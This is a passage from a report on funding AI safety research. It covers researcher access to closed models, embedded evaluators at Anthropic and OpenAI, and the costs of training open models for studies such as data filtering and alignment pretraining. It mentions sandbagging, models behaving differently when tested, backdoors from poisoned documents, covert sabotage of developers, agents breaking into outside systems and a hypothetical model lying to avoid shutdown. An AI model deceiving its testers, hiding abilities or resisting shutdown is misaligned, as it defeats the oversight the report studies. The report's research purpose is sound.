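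| Token probabilities | How likely the model was to choose each token | Estimating the chance of a harmful answer too rare to turn up in a sample | Customers, for some models, and often only for the likeliest tokens |
| Fine-tuning | A version trained further on the researcher's data | Checking whether a little training brings back abilities the developer tried to remove | A shrinking group of customers |
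| Raw reasoning text | What the model writes to itself before answering | Checking whether a model does badly on a test on purpose | Testers the company chooses |
| Versions without refusal training | Answers to harmful requests | Measuring how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon | Testers the company chooses |
| Activations | The numbers the model computes on the way to an answer | Looking for signs that a model knows it is being tested | A few outsiders working inside the company |
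| Checkpoints | Copies saved during training | Finding out when a bad behaviour first appeared | Testers the company chooses |
| Weights | The whole model | Any of these experiments, on the researcher's own machines | Company staff only |

Access to token probabilities can greatly reduce the number of queries a tester needs. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 100,000 tries. A tester who sees only answers needs about 300,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A tester who can see the probability of every token can estimate the answer's probability from a single query by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This doesn't work if the API returns only the most likely tokens, because the tokens in a rare answer are usually not among them.

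Fine-tuning is becoming harder to buy. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and to inactive ones in July, according to its *Deprecations* list. Remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Anthropic does not offer fine-tuning through its own API, though it has had a preview on Amazon's cloud. Researchers who want to test whether a few hundred examples would undo the safety training of a leading closed model will soon have few ways to pay for the experiment.

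Researchers can also lose access to models they have already studied, which prevents them from repeating their experiments. OpenAI is due to shut down the original version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after its release. Money may help a little. OpenAI says its sales team can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, and Anthropic lets researchers apply to use certain retired models at the normal price.

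Only selected testers get access to raw reasoning text and to model versions without refusal training. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI let several outside groups read its reasoning to spot "sandbagging", in which a model hides its abilities because it has noticed a test. Groups testing for cyber and biological risks used versions with and without safety measures. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes both arrangements and their conditions. Testers sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. Under the sample contract in the post, everything a tester learns from an unreleased model is OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI offers to pay testers in cash or API credits regardless of what they find, and some decline.

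### Why answers alone are a weak test

Testers call ordinary API use "black-box" access because they see only the model's inputs and outputs. "White-box" access lets them inspect and change the whole model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, give the fullest argument that outside audits need more than a model's outputs.

Black-box tests can find failures in a model but cannot show that it has none. A model accepts too many possible inputs to try them all, so testers have to guess which ones matter. They can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A developer who knows the tests could also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

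Casper and colleagues illustrate this with a model that might adjust its answers to flatter users' politics. A black-box tester can tell the model that a user is conservative or liberal and compare the answers, but a hundred matching pairs do not rule out a difference in the next one. With access to the activations, the tester can train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics, which is much stronger evidence that its answers won't depend on them.

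White-box access also makes attacks more efficient. A tester with the weights can calculate how each small change to a prompt would affect the answer, and use this to search automatically for prompts that break the safety training. These prompts often look like nonsense, so a person would be very unlikely to think of them. Testers who can fine-tune the model can look for abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. Casper and colleagues also want testers to see documentation, training data and the company's own test results, since these show where problems are likely.

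The argument has limits that its authors partly acknowledge. On language models, some black-box methods work about as well as those that need deeper access, and many of the best attacks are prompts that people wrote by hand. Methods for reading a model's activations were still unreliable in 2024. Several of the paper's authors, including Hobbhahn, worked at Apollo Research, whose business is testing models. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for starting with black-box access because black-box tests suit any kind of model, show how the system behaves in practice and carry less risk than deeper access. It treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor needs and leaves open when auditors need more.

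The right level of access therefore depends on the claim a researcher wants to check. Seeing only a model's answers is enough to measure how often a product gives bad medical advice, but good answers are weak evidence that a model has no hidden goal, because a model with one might behave well whenever it suspected a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this awareness of being tested as one of three reasons not to rely on tests of the finished model. The other two are that a model can do harm inside the company long before its release, and that the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model.

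### What researchers can apply for

OpenAI and Anthropic give safety researchers free credits, but the amounts are small. OpenAI offers up to $1,000, which expires after 12 months, and reviews applications four times a year. Applicants must currently be affiliated with a university or other research organisation, or work at a nonprofit that does research, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. Anthropic usually gives $1,000 and decides once a month. Its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) says the company sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week. Both schemes cover only models that any customer can use.

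At the $4 an hour that Anthropic reported for its August agents, $1,000 pays for 250 agent-hours, roughly the inference for one run on one of the ten failures in that experiment. A donor could easily replace a $1,000 award with $20,000 for each of the world's roughly 1,100 safety researchers, which would cost $22 million. Usage credits are among the simplest things a donor can buy, because they require only an ordinary account with the developer. OpenAI has also announced free ChatGPT subscriptions for up to 100,000 academics, in a programme that R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes as offering model access, training and support. The programme does not help researchers who need to see inside the model.

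Anthropic's fellowship offers more money but not much more access, since fellows mainly use open models and public APIs. Fellows receive $3,850 a week for four months and are mentored by Anthropic staff. They must already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada and must live there during the programme. Anthropic reports that over 40% of earlier fellows received a full-time job offer, so the programme is partly a route to the access that employees have. The programme is no longer only about AI safety, which is now one of five research streams, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*.

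Government institutes get more access. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. The UK AI Security Institute also tests unreleased models. These agreements are voluntary, and a private donor cannot join them. A donor can support researchers who collaborate with the institutes, or fund tests that the institutes could run on models other researchers cannot access.

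### Usage rules and the safe harbour proposal

Even ordinary access can end if a safety test looks like misuse. Researchers studying jailbreaks have to send harmful requests, and a company's automatic checks may flag these as misuse. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's credit scheme exempts researchers from the company's usage policy. Anthropic acts against any organisation whose prompts break the rules too often. It can exempt people who already work closely with an Anthropic employee, if an internal process approves them, and it directs other jailbreak researchers to a programme that pays for reports of safety flaws. OpenAI tells researchers to appeal if they think it has suspended them by mistake.

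These rules favour people the companies already know. A researcher without contacts risks losing an account, perhaps in the middle of a project, and may avoid the most sensitive questions.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith and responsibly reporting what they find. Universities or other independent bodies would help decide who counts as a researcher and review appeals against suspensions. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

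The main difficulty with a safe harbour is that a criminal could pose as a researcher. Independent vetting reduces this risk, and a donor could pay for it. Ten reviewers at an assumed $200,000 each would cost $2 million a year, far less than a GPU cluster. Companies would still have to accept the reviewers' decisions. A safe harbour would also protect only the access researchers already have, so it would help them study jailbreaks but not questions that require access to a model's activations.

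### Evaluators inside the companies

The largest recent change in outside access came from company promises that donors did not pay for. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same. Both companies were under pressure after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems.

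The two sides then argued about who would control the results. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story, reports that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. The companies' existing contract language with some testers could bar those testers from publishing confidential information without consent.

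Anthropic moved first, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. It has since become clearer that "evaluator" covers several quite different arrangements:

| Evaluator and company | What they examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Six people with company hardware, office space and access to internal systems; Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions |
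| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrow access; needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers without being caught | Six people for four months; OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A sample of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records; METR sets priorities within the agreed limits |
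| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks; raw reasoning from a handful of models; no publishing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The insides of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some |

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, another Reuters story, describes Anthropic's three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier need approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and need no approval, although Anthropic can still make redactions. METR is in the third, where it can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. Even METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

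OpenAI's arrangements are tighter. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

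In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. He also doubted that Goodfire's role was much more than contract work. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, HeadTopics' copy of an NPR story, reports both Von Arx's objections and OpenAI's reply.

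Staff may also hesitate to talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a copy of a CNBC report. Either way, employees who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less, and access to documents cannot fully make up for that.

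Donors can help evaluators stay independent. OpenAI is paying for Transluce's compute, but Transluce takes no payment for its staff. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluation work, but is discussing pilots in which nonprofits would use their own funds, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In these cases a donor would pay for staff rather than GPUs. Assuming $500,000 a year per evaluator, twenty evaluators at each of five companies would cost $50 million a year.

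The commercial plans are much larger. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Together that averages at least $400 million a year, nearly twice Chuzeville's estimate of all strict AI safety funding in 2025. However, Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and a number of evaluators have signed an open letter arguing that evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they evaluate.

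Philanthropy has a milder version of the same problem. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. A nonprofit that gets most of its income from Anthropic's founders and staff would meet that rule, but a harsh report on Anthropic could still reduce the value of its donors' shares. Evaluators could limit the problem by using several funders or by taking multi-year grants that donors cannot withdraw after an unwelcome finding.

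### Why companies refuse paying customers

A company has little reason to sell deep access at any price a donor would pay. Even $100 million is less than 0.01% of Anthropic's value at its IPO, and theft of a model's weights could cost the company far more and couldn't be undone.

Companies also worry about partial copying. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models through the API for less than $20. Their attack relied on token probabilities, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. Raw reasoning text creates a similar risk because a competitor could train its own model on it. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the full text.

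Misuse is a stronger reason for withholding versions without refusal training, since such a model will answer any request. Companies now also restrict some abilities of their released models. OpenAI limits the full cyber abilities of its strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, to selected users, as Axios reported in September 2026. Organisations that protect critical infrastructure, nonprofits and maintainers of open-source software can apply for subsidised access through its Daybreak programme. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that applying does not guarantee funding or access to a model. A safety group with enough money to study these abilities may therefore still be refused access.

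Deep access also creates legal risks for a company. Evaluators might see customers' private data or advice from the company's lawyers, which explains two of the limits on METR's access at Anthropic. A written finding may help someone sue the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state called a loss of control. A company facing such a lawsuit is probably more careful about what outsiders write down.

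Giving outsiders access also takes staff time, because they need accounts, secure equipment and someone to answer questions. When OpenAI asked outside experts to review how it had tested its open-weight model gpt-oss for dangerous abilities, the review took several weeks, even though the experts were checking only methods and results.

Casper and colleagues think companies can solve much of this. A company could let researchers run any analysis on its servers without letting them copy the weights. Researchers might first develop their code on a mock model, then send it to the company to run on the real one. For the most sensitive work, evaluators could work at the company's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Financial auditors already handle secrets under contracts and professional rules. Casper and colleagues add that rival companies regularly recruit employees,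 who may therefore leak more than auditors would.

A donor could pay to develop a system that gives outside researchers limited access to a closed model's internals, which would reduce the demands on company staff and some of the security risk. Designing one is difficult because certain combinations of activations and weights would let a researcher reconstruct the model, so someone has to decide which requests are safe. The company would also have to want to use the system, which a grant can't guarantee.

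### What researchers can use instead

Open-weight models are the most practical substitute, because researchers can study and change them without asking anyone. Results from open models only sometimes carry over to closed ones. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as attacks on open models. But the training method that Wen and colleagues developed on small open models in April 2026 made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 4.

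Open models probably work best for developing tools and for studying behaviour that most language models share. Researchers cannot use them to determine whether a particular closed model is safe, because that depends on its own training. Nor can they learn much from open models about behaviour that appears only in the most capable systems, if those are closed. Tracing a behaviour to its origin requires a fully open model, which is one reason some people want donors to fund new ones.

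Large open models are expensive to run. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), funded by the US National Science Foundation and run by a team at Northeastern University, hosts them for researchers. They need only a laptop to write code that reads or changes a model's activations and send it to NDIF's machines. The project's leader, David Bau, is one of Casper's co-authors, and the service works much like the remote access they recommend for closed models. It is useful evidence that such access is technically workable, although NDIF has no commercial secrets to protect.

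Donors could fund more hosting of this kind cheaply. A model with 405 billion weights, about the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, runs comfortably on around 16 H100s. At October's index price of $2.74 an hour for each GPU, running them all year costs about $384,000, and many groups could share them.

Researchers get the most complete access by taking a job at a company. Ryan Greenblatt had an employee's access at Anthropic without joining, but this depended on the company's invitation. Researchers who join a company must follow its priorities and confidentiality rules. A donor who wants independent criticism loses some of it each time a good outside researcher leaves for a company.

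Laws could give outsiders access to closed models that money can't buy. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate any general-purpose model if the information it has requested does not settle whether the developer is complying with the law. The Commission can also investigate systemic risks by evaluating models that the Act classes as posing them, mainly because of their capabilities and training compute. In both cases it can demand access, including through technical means beyond the API, and appoint independent experts to help. The White House accord that several US companies signed in September 2026 includes outside auditors, but it is voluntary. Casper and colleagues expect companies to limit outsiders' access unless the law requires otherwise, and the recent negotiations mostly support this view. The European powers belong to regulators, so a researcher with an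 idea for an experiment has no right to use them.

This makes deep access a poor place for donors to spend billions directly. They can usefully pay for credits, shared hosting of open models, and evaluators who do not depend on the companies for income. They can also fund policy work on a right of access for researchers. If that work succeeded, it could make later spending on compute more valuable, because researchers could use the compute on the models they most need to study.

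## Training open models for safety research

Researchers who can't see how a company trained its closed model can train a model of their own. This costs much more than studying a finished open-weight model, so it makes sense only for questions that a finished model can't answer.

### What a finished model cannot show

Suppose an open-weight model often lies to avoid a shutdown. Researchers can study the behavior and try to remove it, but they can't find out when it appeared or what caused it. The model might have learned it from science fiction, or from later training that happened to reward lying.

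With a fully open model that lies, researchers can trace when the lying began and search the training data for documents that might have taught it. Finding such documents doesn't prove that they caused the lying. To test that, researchers have to train two models the same way, except that one never sees the documents, and compare them. Testing whether filtering the training data prevents a dangerous ability also takes two models.

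Many models fall between open-weight and fully open, and Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* describes openness as a matter of degree.

The best-known early attempt to make such research possible was Pythia, a family of models with about 70 million to 12 billion weights that EleutherAI released in 2023. EleutherAI trained them on the same public data in the same order and published checkpoints from throughout training. Researchers used them to study how models memorise text and gain new abilities. Pythia has aged quickly, according to *Introducing Olmicro*, the Allen Institute for AI's announcement of a newer family. Pythia's largest model scores about as well as guessing on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge, and can read only 2,048 tokens at a time. A donor who pays for models like these should expect to pay for new ones every few years.

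### Filtering out dangerous biology

Language models learn some biology that could help a person make a weapon. Developers usually address this after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, by training the model to refuse certain questions or by disrupting the activations it uses to answer them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can usually undo these safeguards with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

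In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing dangerous material from a model's training data would make the model harder to misuse. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, each on 550 billion tokens. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,200, mostly from virology and related fields. For one model, they removed all the flagged documents, which were 8% to 9% of the total. For another, they used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the data for the last stage of training, and kept about half of them as a result. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

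The team then gave the models multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons, where guessing scores 25%. The unfiltered model scored 43%, and the two filtered ones scored 34% and 35%. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the others, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce the models' general abilities.

The filtered models also withstood more than ten times as much adversarial fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific papers.

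However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. None of the defences the team tried, alone or together, held up against fine-tuning combined with dangerous text supplied to the model. The team also tried teaching models false biology but found no convincing benefit, and this training often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions.

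Earlier studies had found that removing toxic text did not reliably make models behave better. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies.

### Adding stories about AI

A model's general tendencies may depend partly on the text about AI in its training data. Much of that text describes machines that deceive people or seize power, and a model that learns to play the part of an AI might copy them. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this with four models that differed only in the text about AI they were trained on. The models had 6.9 billion weights and were trained on about 550 billion tokens.

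One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most mentions of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. In one model's documents, AI systems gave in to temptations such as avoiding a shutdown, and in the other's they resisted.

The team then gave each model questions that described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned. Some of the situations matched those in the invented documents and others did not. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

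| What the model read about AI | Questions that matched the documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most mentions of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, which fits the idea that filtering is better suited to removing facts than tendencies. The effect lasted through identical further training to make the models helpful and safe. Afterwards, when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good stories chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on bad stories also ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text. The team suggests that training can correct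 a behaviour more easily when the model has already learned a clear concept of it.

These results come from short questions, and a model that picks the right answer might still misbehave when it has tools and a long task. The team could not test this because the models were too weak. Training on good stories also did not protect a model against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general.

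### What a controlled study costs

O'Brien and colleagues published enough detail for others to work out the cost of a run. The computation for one of their runs was:

C = 8.32 × P × D

Training usually takes about 6 operations per weight for each training token. These runs took about 8.3, mainly because they repeated some calculations to save memory. With 6.86 billion weights and 550 billion tokens, each run needed about 3.14 × 10²² operations. Each H100 managed about 5.58 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a run took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 GPUs.

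Tice and colleagues report about 20,000 H100-hours for a run of nearly the same size. At October's index price of $2.74 an hour, that costs about $55,000, which is more than the highest MATS compute budget provides in three months. A controlled study needs one run for each variant and may also need repeats with different random seeds.

| Study | Runs | H100-hours | Cost at $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
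| One model with 6.9 billion weights | 1 | 20,000 | $55,000 |
| Four variants | 4 | 80,000 | $219,000 |
| Four variants, five runs of each | 20 | 400,000 | $1.1 million |
| The same 20 runs with 69 billion weights | 20 | 4 million | $11 million |
| The same 20 runs with 69 billion weights and ten times the text | 20 | 40 million | $110 million |

The last two rows assume that larger models train as efficiently as small ones, which is probably optimistic. Research also takes more runs than the final design includes. One contract covered all the pretraining for *Deep Ignorance*. It was worth $476,000, about 11 times the cost of a single run at $2.74 an hour.

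Repeating training runs is worth paying for only when the effect is small. Tice and colleagues could not afford repeats, but chance is very unlikely to explain a drop from 45% to 9%. Chance could explain the loss of 2 to 4 points on general tests in their models trained on good stories. If scores vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 2 × √2, or about 2.8 points, so a 3-point loss could easily be due to chance. With five runs of each model, the standard error of the difference between the averages is 2 × √(2/5), or about 1.3 points, and a 3-point loss would probably be real.

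Researchers can save money if the change they are testing comes late in training. The last stage in these studies used 50 billion of the 550 billion tokens. A team could therefore pretrain one model and branch it into 20 versions for the last stage, which would take about 55,000 H100-hours instead of the 400,000 needed for 20 full runs. This would cut the cost from $1.1 million to about $150,000, but the repeats would no longer measure how much results vary between pretraining runs.

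Adding good stories late can work almost as well as including them throughout training. Tice and colleagues also tried giving a finished base model just 1 billion extra tokens, half of them good stories. After further training, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, against 13.2% for the model trained on good stories throughout. Training on 1 billion tokens takes about 36 GPU-hours, or $100. Researchers can now test many variations cheaply, but they needed full training runs to learn that starting late loses so little. Filtering probably can't be started late in the same way, because a model already trained on the dangerous papers may retain their contents.

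### How many people it takes

These studies had small teams. *Deep Ignorance* has ten authors, of whom one led the pretraining and filtering, another led the attacks, five gave technical and other support, and three advised. *Alignment Pretraining* has six authors, including O'Brien. Running each variant five times instead of once takes few extra people, because the team has already prepared the data and code.

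A team of six costs $1.5 million a year, assuming $250,000 per person. Compute for four runs adds $219,000, or 13% of the total, and with 20 runs compute is 42%. Donors can therefore raise the budget considerably without hiring, although most of the money in studies of this size still goes to people.

Both projects took more people than their small teams suggest, because they built on open training software and datasets from groups such as EleutherAI, Ai2 and Hugging Face. Tice and colleagues write that their paper would not exist without them. The company Prime Intellect also helped O'Brien and colleagues with hardware faults during pretraining. A donor who wants more of these experiments may need to fund the people who maintain the shared tools.

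Much larger models need more engineers. Marin, an open project run by the nonprofit Open Athena, grew from one full-time employee to ten in a year (Hall 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). If the $110 million study needed ten engineers as well as six researchers, their combined pay would be $4 million a year, less than 4% of the total. Such a study is one of the few ways a small group of human researchers could use more than $100 million of compute for a clear purpose. But engineers who can keep thousands of GPUs training for weeks are hard to find, and AI companies also want to hire them.

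### Who pays for fully open models

Most of the money for fully open models comes from governments and people connected with the chip industry, not from safety funders. The largest award went to Ai2, a nonprofit Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA announced $152 million for Ai2 to build fully open models for science ($75 million from the foundation and $77 million from NVIDIA). The total is about 70% of Chuzeville's figure for all strict AI safety funding in 2025.

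*Olmo 3* (2025) introduced a family of Olmo models, Ai2's main line, that comes with everything from the training data to the final model. The newer Olmicro models, released in November 2026, have between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights and come with 1,707 checkpoints. The largest trains in about a week on 128 GPUs, but the smallest takes about a day on eight, so a university group could repeat that run many times. Ai2 reports that outside researchers have used its open releases to find unintended behaviour in models and to trace how reasoning abilities develop.

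Marin has the most ambitious current run. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) credits the compute to a gift from the foundation of Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, and his wife Lori. The model has 535 billion weights but uses only 23 billion of them for each token. Pretraining on 18 trillion tokens was due to end on 1 December. By the formula above, counting only the active weights, the run would take about 1.7 million H100-hours, or $4.7 million. An earlier Marin model of this type achieved only about half its theoretical saving in training time, so $9 million may be closer.

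Switzerland pays for its own model, Apertus, mainly through public institutions. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, develop it with the national supercomputing centre, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights (Swiss AI Initiative, *Apertus*). People downloaded it more than 4 million times in its first year, but Ibrahim (2026) reports in *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that it is still weak on some important tasks. Version 2.0 is now training on thousands of GPUs for release in 2027, according to Blick's *Apertus 2.0*. One of the project's leaders justified it by saying Switzerland can't count on access to foreign AI.

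In September 2026, a research institute in Abu Dhabi released K2 Horizon, a set of six fully open models with up to 375 billion weights (CNA, *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*).

Gifts from safety funders have been far smaller. Coefficient Giving, under its old name, helped fund EleutherAI, whose whole budget was under $3 million a year in early 2025, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). EleutherAI's head, Stella Biderman, had turned down an investor who offered to raise $100 million if it gave up its nonprofit status. She told the newspaper that foundations often ask how they can know EleutherAI won't "pull an OpenAI". Other help came as compute. The GPU cloud company CoreWeave donated GPUs for building the filters in *Deep Ignorance*, and both safety studies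 received computing time on a public supercomputer in Bristol.

A donor who cares only about safety has little reason to pay for another general-purpose open model, since others already do. The funding gap is for the extra training runs needed for experiments. Twenty runs of a model with 6.9 billion weights would cost less than 1% of the award to Ai2, and governments that want a national model and chip makers have little reason to fund them.

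### Do small models predict large ones?

Models with 6.9 billion weights are far smaller than the strongest commercial ones, so results from them may not hold at full scale. General performance is predictable from smaller models. Ai2 fitted a trend line to the four smaller Olmicro models and predicted the largest one's benchmark score to within 0.3 points. Hall reports that Marin's scaling rules predict the performance of models 300 times larger to within 0.2%. But these comparisons don't cover safety.

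There is less evidence on how safety traits scale. Ji and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to behave differently tend to slide back towards what they learned in pretraining, and that this pull grows with model size and the amount of data. Tice and colleagues and *Positive Alignment* (2026) both cite this finding. If it holds for the largest models, pretraining data matters more for them than for small ones, which is a reason to study it. But the finding does not show that a 1% share of good stories would still be enough.

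The cost depends partly on whether larger models need more good examples. Tice and colleagues cite Alexandra Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in models with anywhere from 600 million to 13 billion weights. If good examples work the same way, a large model needs no more of them than a small one. If they have to stay at 1% of the text, Marin's 18 trillion tokens would need 180 billion tokens of stories, about 33 times as many as Tice and colleagues used in pretraining and the last stage combined.

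The obvious test is to repeat the four-variant study at several model sizes, which would show whether the gap between 45% and 9% shrinks as models grow. Four runs with 69 billion weights and ten times the text would cost about $22 million. If the amount of text grows with the model, a model a tenth of the size costs a hundredth as much to train, so the smaller runs would add little to the total. A gap that large can also be detected with few repeated runs. Larger models could attempt the longer tasks on which sabotage or pretended alignment might show up. Tice and colleagues chose to train several weak models instead of fewer capable ones, but a donor could pay to train several capable ones.

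### Capabilities and misuse

Open training could also speed up AI progress by giving everyone a working recipe. This is a weak objection to the two safety studies because they used existing designs. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their unfiltered model reached 50% on a standard test of weapons-related biology and spent the rest of their budget on the filtering experiments.

The objection is more serious for projects like Marin, which publishes its methods as it goes. One of these methods cut training time 3.6-fold in practice, and any company can copy it. The leading companies probably learn little from Marin's models themselves. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer 2026) estimates that Marin's Snowball model is nine to fifteen months behind open-weight models of similar size. Smaller developers could gain more. The gap may also close, since the makers of K2 Horizon say they want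 to show that a fully open model can be competitive.

Misuse is a risk because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. O'Brien and colleagues argue that their models are weaker than others anyone can already download, and they did not publish the text they had removed from the training data. Tice and colleagues released a model trained on extra stories of AI behaving badly. They say the stories had a modest effect and that someone who wants a misaligned model has simpler ways to make one. These are good arguments for models this weak, but a team that trained a much more capable model on unfiltered biology text would need a better one.

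Such a team could keep the riskier models private, because a controlled experiment requires control of the training but not public release. It could publish the filtered model and keep the unfiltered one on a server where approved researchers could run experiments, much as NDIF hosts open models today. Restricting access would make it harder for outsiders to check the results, so the funder could pay a separate group to repeat one of the runs.

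## How much of the money goes to AI developers

A donor who buys agent labour usually pays Anthropic or OpenAI, because the best agents run on those companies' closed models, while a donor who rents GPUs to train an open model pays them nothing directly. How much the developer gains depends on what it costs to answer each request.

### Where a dollar goes

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion on serving its paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). That is about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, most of it paid to suppliers of computing power, and Anthropic had 85 cents left. Partner fees and marketing took another 19 cents, and all other costs, mainly research, took about 70 cents, so Anthropic made an operating loss of 4 cents on the dollar.

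A charity that buys directly from Anthropic pays no partner fee, but if it buys through Amazon or Google, the reseller keeps a share. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) estimates that share at about 16 cents per dollar in 2025, which would leave Anthropic 69 cents.

The 85 cents is the best starting point for a charity's purchase, because Anthropic does not have to do more research or marketing to serve one more customer. But the true figure could be lower for two reasons. The first is that extra requests may need expensive chips. In the third quarter Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than its long-term supply, according to the filing quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo 2026). If that compute cost twice the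 average, serving a dollar of requests would cost 29 cents and leave 71.

The other reason is that Anthropic has had more demand than it can serve. When it has sold all its capacity, a charity's requests displace another customer's, so Anthropic's revenue hardly changes. This would not last, since Anthropic can raise prices or buy more capacity.

The margin also depends on how Anthropic divides one shared pool of compute between customers and research, and the company does not disclose how it decides the split. High margins are also recent. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025) put the 2024 margin at −94%, meaning each dollar of sales cost $1.94 to serve. On these figures, customers' spending in 2024 lost Anthropic money rather than subsidising it.

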